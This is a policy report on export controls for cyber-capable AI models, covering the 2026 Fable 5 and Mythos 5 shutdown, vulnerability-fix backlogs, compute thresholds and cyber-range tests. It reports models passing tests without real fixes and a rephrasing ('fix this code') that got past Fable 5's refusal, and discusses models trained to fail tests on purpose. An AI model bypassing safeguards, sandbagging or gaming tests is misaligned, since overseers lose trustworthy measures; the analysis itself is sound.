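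Security is a good reason to treat a model's weights more strictly than questions put to the model. Someone who holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards and run it without oversight. When the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse a request, close an account or correct a weak safeguard.

The distinction is harder on a maintainer who wants to run the model privately. The library's flaw is still secret, and the maintainer may not want to send the details to a company in another country. If the model's weights are already public, none of the export rules in the table would stop the maintainer from running it. If the weights are private, the developer might need a licence to install the model abroad, and is unlikely to apply for one on behalf of a volunteer.

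Controls on weights also don't stop an attacker from sending the maintainer's request to the same hosted model. The developer can try to tell the two apart with classifiers, but these analyze only the conversation, and Fable 5's new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests after the June order ended. Criminal law uses the distinction that matters most, whether the person has permission. In his executive order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". That covers the attacker and excludes the maintainer without defining a dangerous model. But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, and they can't prosecute many attackers.

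### Public or secret criteria

A government that restricts models by capability has to choose how much of the test to publish. If the criterion is public, companies can work out whether it covers them and object if it is badly drafted. Public criticism exposed the faults in the 2015 proposal, and the Chinese ministries specifically asked for comments on their thresholds.

Companies can also design products to stay just below a published limit. An agent that plans 19 steps is hardly safer than one that plans 20, and a developer could stop training slightly short of 10^26 operations. If the rule relied on a published set of cyber tasks, a developer could train a model to do badly on them while keeping most of the underlying skill. Users might then recover that skill with further training or better instructions.

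China's top-ten criterion is harder to evade in this way, but it always covers ten models, however dangerous or harmless they are. A company could also need a licence one month and not the next because a competitor had released a better model.

Secrecy makes it harder to prepare a model for the test and avoids giving the public a list of the attacks the government fears most. These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but weaker reasons to hide the threshold. Under the executive order, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A developer may therefore learn that its model qualifies without learning how narrowly, and customers and rivals cannot tell whether officials have treated similar models alike. The suspicion that the June order was retaliation against Anthropic shows that this can make people distrust a government's motives, even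 when it has acted in good faith.

Secrecy also does not fully prevent evasion. The voluntary process lets developers ask whether a model still under development meets the designation, so a developer that asked about several versions could learn roughly where the line is.

The government could publish the abilities it measures, the result that leads to designation and the consequences of designation, while keeping secret the particular systems that models have to attack. Schools and licensing boards similarly publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the questions secret until the exam. Independent experts with security clearances could repeat some of the tests. A developer could still train a model to hide one of the published abilities, so officials would need to change the tasks often and look for signs of deliberate failure.

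How much secrecy is acceptable depends on the consequences of designation. If designation leads to a voluntary 30-day preview, a mistake does little harm and a secret test is tolerable. A licence requirement that can take a model away from its users should come with a published standard and a way to challenge the decision. The executive order provides neither. Like most such orders, it also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disputes a designation would need other legal grounds.

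## How much do defenders lose when access to a capable model is cut?

Nobody appears to have measured what defenders lost when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Indirect evidence suggests that most defenders lost little during the 18-day shutoff, because they could use other models and were already finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. Attackers probably lost even less, unless the bypass that alarmed officials was as serious as they said. The result could be different if a cut lasted longer or affected a model with no close substitute.

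### Moussouris's argument

Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar text, read the research paper behind the dispute after Anthropic sent it to her privately and asked for her opinion. While the models were offline, she wrote in Luta Security's essay *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen the paper.

By her account, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Claude model, to look for security problems in this code, but Fable 5 refused. The request "fix this code" worked. After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts that test the models' repairs. Like the library maintainer's test file, such a script can also help an attacker.

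Moussouris argued that the requests worked because they were defensive. Defenders need a model to fix a file, explain why the fix matters and write a test for it, and she thought removing that ability would make the model worse at repairing code and checking the repair. She thought the same was true of every capable model, including foreign and open-weight ones that American export controls cannot reach, and she expected many of those to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months. She compared the order with the 2013 controls on intrusion software, whose broad wording had also accidentally covered defensive work. She concluded that restricting the models would harm defence "while doing nothing to impede attackers".

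Anthropic chose who saw the paper, so readers could not check her account against another outsider's. But she sits on one of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committees and is not a company spokesperson.

She had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", but Anthropic soon introduced a classifier that, by its account, blocked the technique almost every time. As she had predicted, this hurt defenders, because Fable 5 then passed harmless coding requests to an older, weaker model more often. The classifier filters conversations without removing the model's underlying ability, so its success doesn't show whether a developer could remove that ability.

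Her claim about attackers is harder to reconcile with the rest of the argument. If other models could do what Fable 5 did, attackers and defenders could both switch to them. Turner reported that many who signed the open letter against the order said they already used other models for security audits every day, yet they also wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Both statements can be true if Fable 5 was somewhat better than its rivals. In that case attackers lost something too, and the argument is incomplete without a reason why defenders lost more.

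### When a restriction helps defence

A restriction improves security only if attackers lose more from it than defenders do. Both losses can be counted in flaws that attackers exploit each month. The restriction then helps if:

A × b₁ × (1 − s₁) > D × b₂ × (1 − s₂) × f × e

- A is the number of flaws attackers would exploit with the model's help, and D is the number defenders would find with it.
- b₁ and b₂ are the shares of attackers' and defenders' use that the restriction really blocks.
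- s₁ and s₂ are the shares of the blocked work that attackers and defenders can do with other tools.
- f is the share of defenders' discoveries that software makers fix before attackers get to them.
- e is the share of those flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for e, the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) put that share at about 1.4%. Suppose that with the model, attackers would exploit 20 flaws a month and defenders would find 1,000. Suppose also that all defenders obey the restriction, and that each side can do 80% of the blocked work with other tools.

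| Case | Attackers' loss | Defenders' loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restriction blocks half of attackers' use, and makers fix half the flaws in time | 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2 | 1,000 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.014 = 1.4 | Helps slightly |
| It blocks only a quarter of attackers' use | 20 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 1 | 1.4 | Harms |
| It blocks a quarter, but makers fix only a tenth of the flaws in time | 1 | 1,000 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.014 = 0.28 | Helps |

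The last row counts against the usual argument for defenders' access. Finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed, so the slower the repairs, the less defenders lose when they can't look for more flaws. The complaint that Project Glasswing has produced few fixes is therefore also a reason to think that a short interruption did little damage.

The inequality is crude because it treats an exploited flaw in a little-used program as equal to one in Windows and ignores other defensive work, such as investigating a break-in. The 1.4% is also an average over all recorded flaws, many of which software makers had already fixed. Attackers might exploit a larger share of the serious flaws that remain unfixed.

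Access restrictions usually favour attackers, because a hospital's security team obeys the law while a criminal uses a stolen account. Attackers did not gain this advantage in June 2026, because Anthropic shut off the models for everyone, including anyone misusing an account. Whether losing Fable 5 hurt defenders more than attackers therefore depends on substitutes and the speed of repair.

Mythos 5 is a simpler case because Anthropic had given it only to trusted organisations. Attackers therefore lost almost nothing when access was cut, unless one of those organisations was passing on its access, as officials suspected of a South Korean company, or someone had broken in, as happened with an earlier Mythos model in April. The defenders' loss may have been small, but the cutoff did little to hinder attackers in return.

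### What defenders gain from the models

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos models to find and fix flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. On 2 June, ten days before the shutdown, Anthropic announced it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations.

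The severity ratings should be read with some caution. *Glasswing* (2026), an article from the German AI news site KIberblick, cites an analysis of findings in which Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Microsoft, a Glasswing partner, has the most striking record of repairs. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) reports that the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026. It fixed another 1,093 in November, which brought the year's total above 5,100. *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) puts its average a year earlier at around 100 a month.

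Microsoft credits AI for the volume, but the totals do not separate the flaws Mythos found from those other models found. They still show what a company can achieve when it owns the code and employs the people who repair it, so f in the inequality can be high for Microsoft. Customers still have to install the updates, and Krebs reported that corporate security teams were under strain because they often test updates before deploying them.

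Defenders also did well with models that the June order did not cover. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer who later signed the open letter, went further, writing in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it was simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, defenders could replace nearly all of what they lost in June. Anthropic has good reason to disagree, since its account of Glasswing depends on Mythos being something new. But Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026)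 reports that language models in general improved on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

### Repairs lag behind discovery

The defenders' record is weakest after a model finds a flaw. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed in early November, compared with 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

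Anthropic counts almost three times as many fixes as VulnCheck. Its disclosure dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects and 629 fixes by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). According to KIberblick, the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". Also according to the article, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products.

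The larger figure still leaves seven in eight reported flaws without a known fix. In May, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's earlier totals of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Since then, the share with a fix has doubled from 6% to 12%, while the number without one has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

People are the bottleneck at several points. By November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. The firms confirmed 94.2% of those as real, including flaws the maintainer does not intend to fix. Anthropic has also sent maintainers thousands of findings without an independent check, often because a project asked for everything at once. These findings have been less reliable. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received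 45 reports. Poireault writes that 19 of the 34 reports Stenberg had examined were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor.

Anthropic's May update, quoted by longform.social, acknowledged that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked the company to slow down because they needed time to design fixes. Those maintainers may even have welcomed a few weeks without new reports.

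Models could relieve the shortage by writing the repairs, the ability Moussouris most wanted to protect. The published evidence is discouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. Both models ran with the looser safeguards their makers offer to approved security users. The researchers varied how much the models could check their own work and how accurate and complete the instructions were.

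A repair counted as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few repairs met both conditions. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying flaw. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to change a program's behaviour, hide a flaw or add a new one than to fix the intended flaw. They still thought models were useful when supervised by engineers who know the code.

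The study tested only six flaws, chosen to be difficult, and stronger models have come out since. The maintainer whose library lacks one size check will get better results. Even so, the study suggests that Moussouris is right about where defenders need help but may overestimate how much help the models gave in mid-2026. When a model proposes a plausible but incomplete repair, an engineer still has to do most of the work, and can do it without Fable 5.

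A backlog of unfixed flaws becomes more dangerous when others can find the same flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in September and 1,670 in November. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 Anthropic will normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before publishing it. Anthropic's reason was that another model is increasingly likely to find a flaw that one model can find.

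Defenders depend less on any one model when another defender may find and report the same flaw first. VulnCheck gives the example of AISLE, which found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. But an attacker may also find a flaw first, which makes every week of delay in fixing it more dangerous.

### What attackers gain

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were using software that security professionals had built to direct AI agents in authorised test attacks. They combined it with cheap open models or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The agency said that AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more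 persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

An American export order can't take a downloaded open model away from anyone. It can cut off a reseller's supply if the developer shuts the model down for everyone or catches the resold accounts. But attackers who exploit old flaws on unpatched machines don't need the best model available. For them, s₁ is close to 1, and restricting Fable 5 would have hindered them very little.

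The rise came two months or more after Fable 5 returned to the public. The agency blamed the rise on tools and models that attackers could have used in June, so its explanation doesn't support the idea that lifting the order caused it.

Japan has reported an even sharper increase. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but the total does not separate them from the rest. A single break-in at a company that serves many others can also produce many reports.

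Even a steady exploitation rate of 1.4% means more exploited flaws when more flaws are recorded. Clubic reported more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, so a steady rate would mean over twice as many exploited. Other measures are lower. Krebs reported that the US government had added 217 flaws to its list of those under attack by early November, when the year's recorded total was about 95,000. (VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes is a separate figure.) Of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck could credit to Anthropic, attackers had exploited two. Either those flaws were of little use to attackers or defenders fixed enough of them in time, but we can't tell which from the count.

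In early November, the British agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. He also warned of a possible surge in the months ahead. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws coming to light. The agency later reported more AI-assisted attacks, which is compatible with this finding, since attackers can strike more victims through flaws that are already known.

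Attackers may also get more out of a given model in future. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but gave several ways this could reverse. One is that the strongest models are expensive to run for long periods, and a defender has to examine everything it owns, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target. Another is that attackers can tolerate more mistakes. A criminal whose AI agent crashes a victim's server can move on, whereas a hospital can't trust an unreliable agent with its records.

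### The 18 days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's public ledger can't show what happened to defenders' work between 12 June and 1 July, because the company published it on 22 May and did not update it until about the start of September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). The customer that sued over the shutdown, a litigation technology company, complained of damage to its business, not of unrepaired flaws.

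Microsoft's monthly totals of security fixes are public but inconclusive. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Plugs Nearly 400 Security Holes*, reports nearly 200 fixes for June, more than 570 for July and at least 398 for August. Microsoft released the June fixes three days before the shutdown, and July's total was almost three times as large, so there was no immediate fall. August's smaller total could in principle reflect flaws that nobody found in late June. However, the totals vary by hundreds from month to month, fixes often come weeks or months after discovery, and Microsoft had other models.

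The ledger supports a rough upper estimate of the loss for open-source software. Maintainers fixed 532 of the flaws Anthropic reported between 22 May and 2 November. If the 18-day shutdown had stopped all such repairs, it would have delayed about 58. At an exploitation rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited fewer than one of those flaws. The real delay was probably much shorter, because maintainers already had more than a thousand unfixed reports to work on. The estimate leaves out commercial software and everything defenders do besides fixing flaws.

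Defenders had also had access to the two models for only three days, so few teams could have reorganised their work around Fable 5 by 12 June. A cut in November, after months of use, would have interrupted much more work. The order also did not name Mythos Preview, the earlier model behind Glasswing's first results.

Anthropic and its partners could answer this question better. They have records of how many confirmed flaws each team found per week before, during and after the shutdown, which models people switched to, and how long repairs took. Comparing teams that had relied on Mythos 5 with similar teams that had not would help separate the effect of the order from the general rise in discoveries.

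### Which defenders have most to lose

The figures support Moussouris on the direction of the harm but not on its scale. Cutting off Mythos 5 took something from vetted defenders and almost nothing from attackers, so it probably left security slightly worse. The effect of suspending Fable 5 depends on what the disputed bypass could do. If at least eight other models could produce the same demonstration, as Anthropic found, attackers lost little and the suspension did slight harm. If officials were right that the bypass unlocked the full abilities of the stronger model, attackers lost a powerful tool that anyone could sign up for. A short suspension would then have done more good than harm, because repairs were so far behind that defenders could not have fixed the exposed flaws quickly.

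Defenders who repair their own code have the most to lose from a long cut in access. A large software company can turn a discovery into an update within weeks, so each month without a strong model leaves flaws open that it could have fixed. It can also afford several suppliers, which reduces the loss. A smaller security firm outside the United States that has built its service around one American model has no such backup, and a rule based on nationality would affect it even if Anthropic could keep serving Americans.

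Volunteer maintainers would miss help in sorting real flaws from false ones and in writing tests for the repairs, but would hardly miss the additional reports. Organisations that only install other people's updates, including most hospitals and local governments, lose nothing on the day access is cut. They are also the easiest targets for the attacks the British agency described, and they protect themselves by installing fixes that already exist.

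## How does the meaning of a control shift after it is adopted?

The meaning of a control shifts when officials reinterpret its wording, when technology changes what the wording covers, or when a government uses the control for a new purpose. All three happened to the rules on intrusion software, and definitional drift has begun with AI. Some drift is useful, because a fixed definition would soon miss the most dangerous models. Drift hurts defenders mainly when officials adopt a broader reading or a new purpose without notice.

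### New readings

The American proposal of May 2015 and the British rules were both written to implement the same Wassenaar text. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a digital rights group, wrote that the American wording could cover fuzzing (automatically feeding a program odd inputs to find flaws), jailbreaking (removing a phone maker's built-in limits) and vulnerability reports, but that the British rules affected none of these.

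BIS then published answers to questions about all three, which Bratus quoted in the comment on the proposal.

| Activity | American proposal, according to BIS | British rules, according to EFF |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Information about it needs no licence | Not affected |
| Jailbreaking | Owners may jailbreak their phones, but exporting a commercial tool specially designed to deliver the jailbreak needs a licence | Not affected |
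| Reporting a flaw | The report and the exploit need no licence, but unpublished information on developing the exploit may | Not affected |

BIS's answers removed the worry about fuzzing and reduced the other two. The British column also needs some caution, because EFF wrote that Britain did not try to control exploits, which appears to conflict with the British guidance that Bromley and Maletta cite.

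Some of the difference between the countries came from new wording. BIS added the phrase "proprietary research", which the Wassenaar states had not used. Officials also gave interpretations that no one could have found in the text. On a public conference call, Randy Wheeler of BIS agreed that vulnerability research was not controlled, then said that software used to help develop zero-day exploits for sale was. EFF objected that researchers use the same software to prove that a flaw is real, so the only difference was whether the exploit was for sale. Under Wheeler's interpretation, a program could become controlled because its owner had decided to sell the exploits it helped produce.

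In the dispute over Fable 5, "jailbreak" meant getting past a model's safeguards. People disagreed about whether the model had been jailbroken when it complied with "fix this code", a request a defender would make. The safeguard failed if it was supposed to keep the model from revealing flaws however a user asked, but it may have held if it was supposed to deny attackers help they could not get elsewhere, since Anthropic said other models could do the same.

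In the White House order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of models but did not mention safeguards, so agencies could test models with safeguards on or off. The choice could decide whether a model is covered. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so they should score about the same with safeguards off, but Fable 5 might score far lower with them on. Officials could switch from one method to the other without changing the order's wording.

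A broad reading can affect users even if no one writes it into a rule, as Fable 5's stricter classifier showed.

### New technology

The 2013 entries covered products specially designed for the "generation" of intrusion software. The drafters were thinking of suppliers like Gamma and Hacking Team. By 2015, according to Bratus, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Microsoft and several startups were making rapid progress on programs that find a flaw and automatically write an exploit to prove the flaw matters. The entries covered these programs because they generate intrusion software, and would have covered more defensive tools as automation improved. A general AI model can now do the same work, but the entries would probably not cover it because its developer did not specially design it for that purpose.

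Numerical thresholds avoid arguments about words like "generation", but they also go out of date. American and Chinese officials have both used 10^26 training operations to pick out the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded that a 10^26 threshold on its own can miss capable models. He says in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that reliance on the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation.

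The disclosure says "most", not all, so it doesn't show that the threshold would have missed Mythos and Fable, the two models the government restricted in June. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, that they could still be above 10^26.

Nesov's rough guesses do show how quickly it could start to miss models like them. He supposes that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods which became available in 2026 cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third. A developer could then train an equal of Fable 5 with 10^26 operations, right at the threshold. More generally, if a certain ability takes C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a threshold T stops catching that ability after

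t = log(C / T) / log(g) years.

With Nesov's figures and a threefold improvement every year, a threshold of 10^26 lasts one year and one of 10^25 lasts about three, so lowering the threshold tenfold adds only about two years.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, and since June has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower figure may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

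David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had defended the June order, made the opposite complaint about a draft bill that used the lower figure. He wrote in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His argument has some support. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. As more companies can afford to train above 10^25, the threshold will cover more that are far from the frontier.

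Sacks was less convincing about how far 10^25 already is below the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the cutoff at about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure a few days later suggests that the gap is less than tenfold for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A fixed threshold can therefore come to miss efficient models that are dangerous while covering larger ones that are not.

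A control based on another measure of training would not necessarily stay useful for longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on the second stage, when models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in hacking ability.

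Tests of hacking ability measure the danger more directly, but they are becoming too easy for models within months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, for the models to attack.

| Date (2026) | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended network, 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a person | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to finish any |
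| May | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower: industrial equipment, which no model had beaten in April | The newer version finished 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy: a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12, and GPT-6 Astra all 11 completed runs |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the April results, and Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports the May results. AISI announced the December results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

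Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

These results are strong evidence that a pass mark quickly becomes outdated. A rule covering any model that could finish The Last Ones would have covered one model in April. By December, the institute needed a much harder test to distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, and that test could not distinguish the successors from each other by whether they finished. The results do not mean that the same models could break into any real company. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, a setup error gave them more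 initial access than intended, and the institute had warned in April that its ranges lacked active defenders.

AISI had predicted part of this in April, when it wrote that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models. It had also shortened its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (2026). Capabilities that start at a fixed threshold would reach almost three times that level after a year at the first rate, and almost six times at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster rate.

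A threshold also becomes less effective once the capability it covers is freely available. Epoch AI found in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability. A rule that restricts only what the best closed model can do today may therefore cover capabilities that anyone can get from a downloadable model by the middle of next year.

### New purposes

In 2012, British officials controlled FinSpy through cryptography rules that were not written for spyware. The emphasis of the intrusion software entries also shifted, although they had served both human rights and security purposes from the beginning. EFF linked their adoption to reports of human rights abuses in countries such as Bahrain and Libya, while BIS based its 2021 rule on national security and anti-terrorism.

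The shift was sharper with AI. Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing in the frontier-model section of his executive order of 2 June 2026, but ten days later Lutnick required a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

This does not show that officials broke the executive order, because the disclaimer covers only its own section and Lutnick relied on export law. The agencies still had seven weeks to develop the test for a "covered frontier model", so it doesn't show that the term changed its meaning either. The short interval also doesn't prove that anyone was planning the licence requirement when Trump signed the order.

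The sequence shows that a disclaimer in one order is a poor guide to what a government will do under another law. A developer who read the section to mean that no licence requirement was coming would have been wrong within ten days. The export rules were what changed in meaning, because Lutnick applied them more broadly than any precedent known to Mayer Brown's lawyers.

In an alert on the executive order, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) had warned that a voluntary scheme could become one that companies feel they must join. It expected this to happen gradually, as more developers took part and those that stayed out came under informal pressure. The licence requirement had a similar effect on Anthropic, though it came faster and through a different mechanism. Anthropic promised closer cooperation on future models as part of getting the restrictions lifted.

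The term "covered frontier model" could also take on a new purpose. The White House order defines it only "for the purposes of this order", and one of those purposes is defensive. Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate. If a later export rule used the same designation to decide which models need a licence, the government would be restricting exports with a list it had created partly to help defenders get models.

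### How to limit drift without freezing the definition

Published interpretations are the quickest remedy. BIS's answers settled the question of fuzzing within weeks, without an amendment. But an interpretation can't fix a badly written rule. BIS wrote that malware that only leaves evidence of a break-in fell outside the definition of intrusion software. Bratus replied that a program can leave such evidence only by carrying out instructions from outside, which is part of what the definition describes. BIS also left single exploits uncontrolled but controlled toolkits designed to generate them. Bratus pointed out that a toolkit may be little more than a collection of exploits with some simple scripts.

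Officials can also depart from an interpretation. Lutnick restricted the use of Anthropic's hosted models despite BIS's opinions on software hosted on American servers. Published opinions would protect users better if BIS had to withdraw them publicly before acting on a different view.

Technical advisory committees have a mixed record. The Commerce Department showed its industry advisers the idea for the 2013 control, and they raised no objection. The outside experts who joined the Wassenaar talks in 2016 were more useful, probably because they worked on specific wording after the 2015 comments had given examples of what the control would catch. A committee reviewing a classified AI benchmark would need members with security clearances. Ropes & Gray notes that the criteria will not go through the public comment process usual for federal standards, so outsiders will have few other ways to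 spot a mistake.

Scheduled review works only if it keeps up with the technology and can change the rules. Wassenaar members meet every year, but they took four years to repair the 2013 text because all of them had to agree. Even a yearly review without such delays would be slow for cyber tests that models beat in months. Trump told agencies to "develop and maintain" their benchmark, which lets them update it at any time, but he set no timetable and did not require them to announce changes.

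An expiry date forces a decision about whether to keep a control. That suits emergency orders like the one against Anthropic, and Rasser's proposal would end such an order after 30 days unless the agency published its findings. Expiry is riskier for an international list like Wassenaar's, which changes only by unanimous agreement. A single state can already block the repair of a bad entry, and if entries expired unless every member renewed them, it could also remove entries that work well.

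All these remedies have to leave room for change. A government that had frozen its test in April 2026 would still be using The Last Ones, and a frozen 10^26 threshold would miss most of the year's Claude models. A shift in meaning can also help defenders, as BIS's narrower readings did in 2015. A sensible compromise is to let officials update tests and numbers quickly, with public notice, but require a new public decision before they use a control for a different purpose or extend it to other kinds of conduct.

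The dispute over 10^25 shows why even this division is hard to apply. Anthropic sees the lower number as keeping the rule aimed at the same abilities as training becomes more efficient, while Sacks sees it as extending the rule to companies it was never meant to cover. Testing the models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would show how many are dangerous, but IT之家 notes that the major laboratories usually keep their training figures secret, so outsiders don't know which models to test.

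## Where does the comparison between intrusion software and AI models fail?

The comparison fails most clearly for models that stay on their developers' servers. A developer can monitor how people use such a model, refuse requests and shut it off, which the maker of a hacking tool cannot do once someone has copied it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much more like the tool. Both kinds of model are harder to control in two other ways. A model's hacking skill comes with its general programming skill, and the model supplies expertise that users of older tools had to find elsewhere. Only a few companies make the strongest models, which makes those models easier for a government to restrict, but open-weight models catch up within months.

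### Purpose

In 2013 the Wassenaar states placed export controls on products made to work with intrusion software. Makers can usually remove parts of these products. If a penetration testing company deletes the module that exploits a certain browser flaw, its product can no longer carry out that attack. BIS relied on this in 2015 when it proposed to ask applicants whether their products had rootkit or zero-day capabilities.

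A developer cannot remove an AI model's hacking ability by deleting a module. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried the nearest equivalent before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company saw the model steadily improve at finding and exploiting flaws during training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both from the public version's training and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

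The company then compared that version with one trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run an attacker's code. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

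| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57 points over Kimi K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so most of the improvement came from training that had no obvious connection with hacking. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. A harder test might separate the two versions more clearly, since both scored near the top of this one.

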